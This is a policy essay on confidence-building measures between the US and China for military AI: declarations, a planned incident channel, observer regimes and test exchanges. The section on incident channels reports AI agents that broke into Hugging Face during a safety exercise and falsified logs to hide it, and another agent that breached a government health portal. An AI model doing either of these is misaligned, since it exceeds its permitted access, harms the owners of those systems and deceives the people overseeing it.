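Some armed forces publish the rules for their own use of AI. Under the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, senior officials had to approve certain weapons before development began and again before units received them. Foreign readers could learn the approval procedure from the directive, but it was little help in finding a particular programme because the department did not have to announce which weapons had passed.

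China has published less about its procedures. In a 2021 position paper quoted in War on the Rocks, it recognised that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and undermine trust between states. An attaché could cite the paper when talking to Chinese officers, but would not learn from it what the PLA was building.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, requires its parties to decide whether each new weapon would break international law. China is a party. The United States is not, but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A good review would greatly interest an observer because it describes how the weapon works and how the army means to use it, but the Protocol does not require states to publish their reviews. States also have not agreed when a software update changes a weapon enough to need a new review.

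### Declarations with many signatories

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration, which is not legally binding, by the end of 2024. Endorsing states promise to test their systems, train the people who use them, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

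Endorsing states also promise to release appropriate information about how they carry out these measures. A government could keep that promise with a detailed account of each system or with a two-page summary of its testing policy. The revised declaration omits the first version's statement that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, has lost support among the major powers. China and the United States both backed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States also backed the 2024 document in Seoul, but China did not. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of about 85 governments endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The declaration encourages states to share information about how they oversee military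 AI, as far as national security permits.

Refusing to endorse such a text is weak evidence that a state has something to hide. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so his government would probably have refused even if it had nothing to hide.

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them, and a later resolution provided for informal discussions in Geneva in 2026. The report and discussions let diplomats compare positions, including those of states with no advanced AI, but don't give them access to military sites. The UN also has an older register in which governments may report their imports and exports of armed drones each year. It records the number of aircraft but not what their software can do.

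### The United States and China, 2024–2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Switzerland in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for prudent and responsible development of military AI, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai.

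The 2024 statement addresses the fear that a rival might let a computer launch its nuclear weapons. But a person can make the final decision and still depend on AI for nearly everything they know about the attack. War on the Rocks cites research in which some language models tended to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. It also reports that a false, AI-generated intelligence report nearly "started a war" between the two countries in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. A promise to leave the final decision to a person would not prevent either problem.

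The next agreement came out of trade negotiations. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI and placed it under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Economic officials therefore led the talks, although defence ministries would know far more about any covert military programme.

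Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), applies the term "super intelligence" to both measures. This is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the term does not limit the agreement to systems more capable than people.

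Bessent described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Trump qualified this almost immediately, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Given that view, he is unlikely to admit Chinese observers to American laboratories.

The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. They were still working on it in November, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the American administration. Officers from both sides did meet in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and again from 18 to 20 November to review rules for encounters at sea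 and in the air, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. The declaration that the two presidents issued with Vladimir Putin that day covers nuclear risks, fuel supplies and two other subjects, but not AI.

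Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a general approved an operation in which drones then chose 200 targets by themselves, that approval would satisfy the second version, but the first would require a person to take part in each of the 200 choices.

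Trump and Xi may not have noticed the difference. Trump said in Shenzhen that both men favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI, but when a reporter asked what these would be, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (iDNES.cz). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Without agreed definitions, even an observer with full access to a command post would not know what to check.

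The formal dialogue was also due to meet in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives the date as the 27th and says that both governments had confirmed it. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. A search in early December found no report that it had taken place and no results from it. So the two presidents have approved the incident channel, but no procedure for it has been published.

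### What an incident channel could tell a rival

The most developed proposals concern what the two sides would report through the channel. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA in October that a likely trigger for a report would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Similar break-ins have already happened elsewhere. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

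Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American policy institute, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She wants both countries' leaders to be told quickly of either if it affects nuclear command systems. Her colleague Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

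Chinese suggestions are in some ways more demanding. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that China and the United States first agree on what counts as a serious risk or a loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report.

All of these proposals address the fear that an attack has begun or is about to begin. How much a notice would calm that fear depends on when it arrives. Suppose an AI agent from state A breaks into the network of a power company in state B, and B thinks there is a 20% chance that A did it on purpose. If B finds the agent first and A then calls the break-in an accident, B learns almost nothing, because a guilty government would say the same. If 90% of guilty governments and 95% of innocent ones would call it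 an accident, B's estimate falls only from 20% to 19%.

Suppose A reports the agent before B notices it. Few attackers would do that. If 5% of guilty governments and half of innocent ones would report first, B's suspicion of A falls to about 2%. A short reporting deadline would therefore reduce suspicion more than a well-worded explanation afterwards.

A government can report quickly only if it knows what has happened. Triolo points out that both countries would first need to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. They would also need technical staff to run the channel, working in their own capitals rather than in each other's. Agents that falsify logs make this harder, since the company may not know what happened.

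Military accidents would be even harder to include. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, but excludes AI used only for military purposes. EU members guard their control over national security, so the exclusion doesn't prove that they distrust each other. But if states that are mostly military allies have left military AI out of a shared system, the United States and China will probably struggle to include it in one.

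A report about a failed military prototype would also reveal that the prototype exists. A government with a covert programme would either keep quiet or describe the system as civilian, and the other side could not send anyone to check. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives periods of tension will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, which gives both sides another reason to keep their reports short.

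### Observers at exercises and demonstrations

Miotto considers using the Vienna Document for AI. This would bring foreign officers closer to the equipment. In the example of the border drones, the neighbouring state could already ask for an explanation under the document's procedure for unusual military activity, and should receive an answer within 48 hours. It could also request an inspection of the area. Both steps address the suspicion that the drones are there to prepare an attack.

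The existing rules would still leave a good deal undisclosed. States must announce a land exercise if it involves at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, or meets one of a few similar thresholds. An exercise in which 600 soldiers launched 5,000 autonomous drones could fall below all of them. The first state to deploy a new type of major weapon must also demonstrate it to the others within a year, but new targeting software in an old drone would probably not count as a new type.

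States could correct this by setting a threshold for uncrewed vehicles and by treating some software changes as new weapons. For example, an army might have to invite foreign officers once an exercise involved more than 500 drones, and show them how operators approve a strike. Observers could then count the drones, but the host would still choose what the software did during the exercise. All 57 participating states would have to agree to the change, and Russia has stopped supplying even the data that the current rules require.

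China does not take part in the Vienna Document. A closer model for the United States and China is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules to prevent dangerous encounters between the American and Soviet navies. The American and Chinese armed forces already have rules for encounters at sea and in the air, which their officers review together every year. They could extend these rules to uncrewed vessels and aircraft. The two sides might agree to mark such craft, keep them a fixed distance from crewed ships and each name an officer for the other to call if a craft behaved strangely.

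Such an extension would reduce the risk that a navigation fault is mistaken for an attack. Each navy could see for itself whether the other's vessels kept their distance, so the extension would not require inspectors or access to software. But it would not ease suspicions of a hidden programme, since a state could follow the rules with the vessels it sailed in public and develop different vessels in secret.

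### Exchanging tests

Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Engineers and officials would describe their methods at the meetings. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, proposes discussing next what developers must do before they may release a system.

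Sharing tests for military AI would mainly address the fear that a rival is being careless. A government may worry more that its rival is rushing an unreliable weapon into service than that it is hiding one. Learning that the rival has a good test is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that the rival uses it. The questions in a test can also reveal which abilities the tester is worried about, so governments may share only questions that are already public.

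They could go further by running the same test on the same model and comparing the results. American engineers could repeat a test on a published Chinese model from the United States, but Chinese engineers could not do the same from China with the leading American models. Neither group could test a military model unless its owner handed it over.

### Good habits or false comfort?

Supporters of these modest steps argue that governments need practice before a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes this case. Sisson does not expect a breakthrough soon, but thinks even a modest agreement could become a foundation for later cooperation.

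The American–Soviet hotline is the best example in their favour. According to War on the Rocks, the two governments set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to add permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016, President Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

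Each step built on an earlier one, but twenty-four years passed between the hotline and the centres, which opened during the same thaw that produced the INF Treaty. The hotline carried messages about events that both governments could see, such as a war or the movement of a fleet, whereas messages about AI will more often concern events that only one side can investigate.

The opposite worry is that a government will mistake an exchange of information for evidence of compliance. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention gives this worry some support. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year about certain laboratories and disease outbreaks. The Soviet Union took part from the following year, while Biopreparat continued its secret work on biological weapons. The declarations did not shrink the programme, though they do not seem to have misled Western intelligence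 agencies.

A numerical example helps separate the two risks. Suppose A sees a 30% chance that B has a covert programme, and B publishes a policy promising human approval of every strike. If 90% of governments without a covert programme and 80% of those with one would publish such a policy, A's suspicion should fall only to about 28%. Reading the policy does A no harm unless A is so reassured that it moves half its analysts to other work, and its own chance of finding the programme drops from 40% to 20%.

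There is little sign of that kind of complacency in Washington. The United States announced its new chip restrictions in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. War on the Rocks identifies a more likely failure, in which negotiating confidence-building measures becomes an end in itself and displaces their practical benefits. The November understanding already looks a little like this, because the American government presented it as a major achievement before either side had defined it.

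For now, the case for talks seems stronger, provided that nobody treats them as a check on military programmes. An incident channel requires few resources and could prevent a war over an accident, even if both governments were hiding a great deal. It would be more useful if the two sides defined an incident, set a deadline for reporting one and held a joint drill. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could instruct their officials to do all three without opening any laboratories to inspection.
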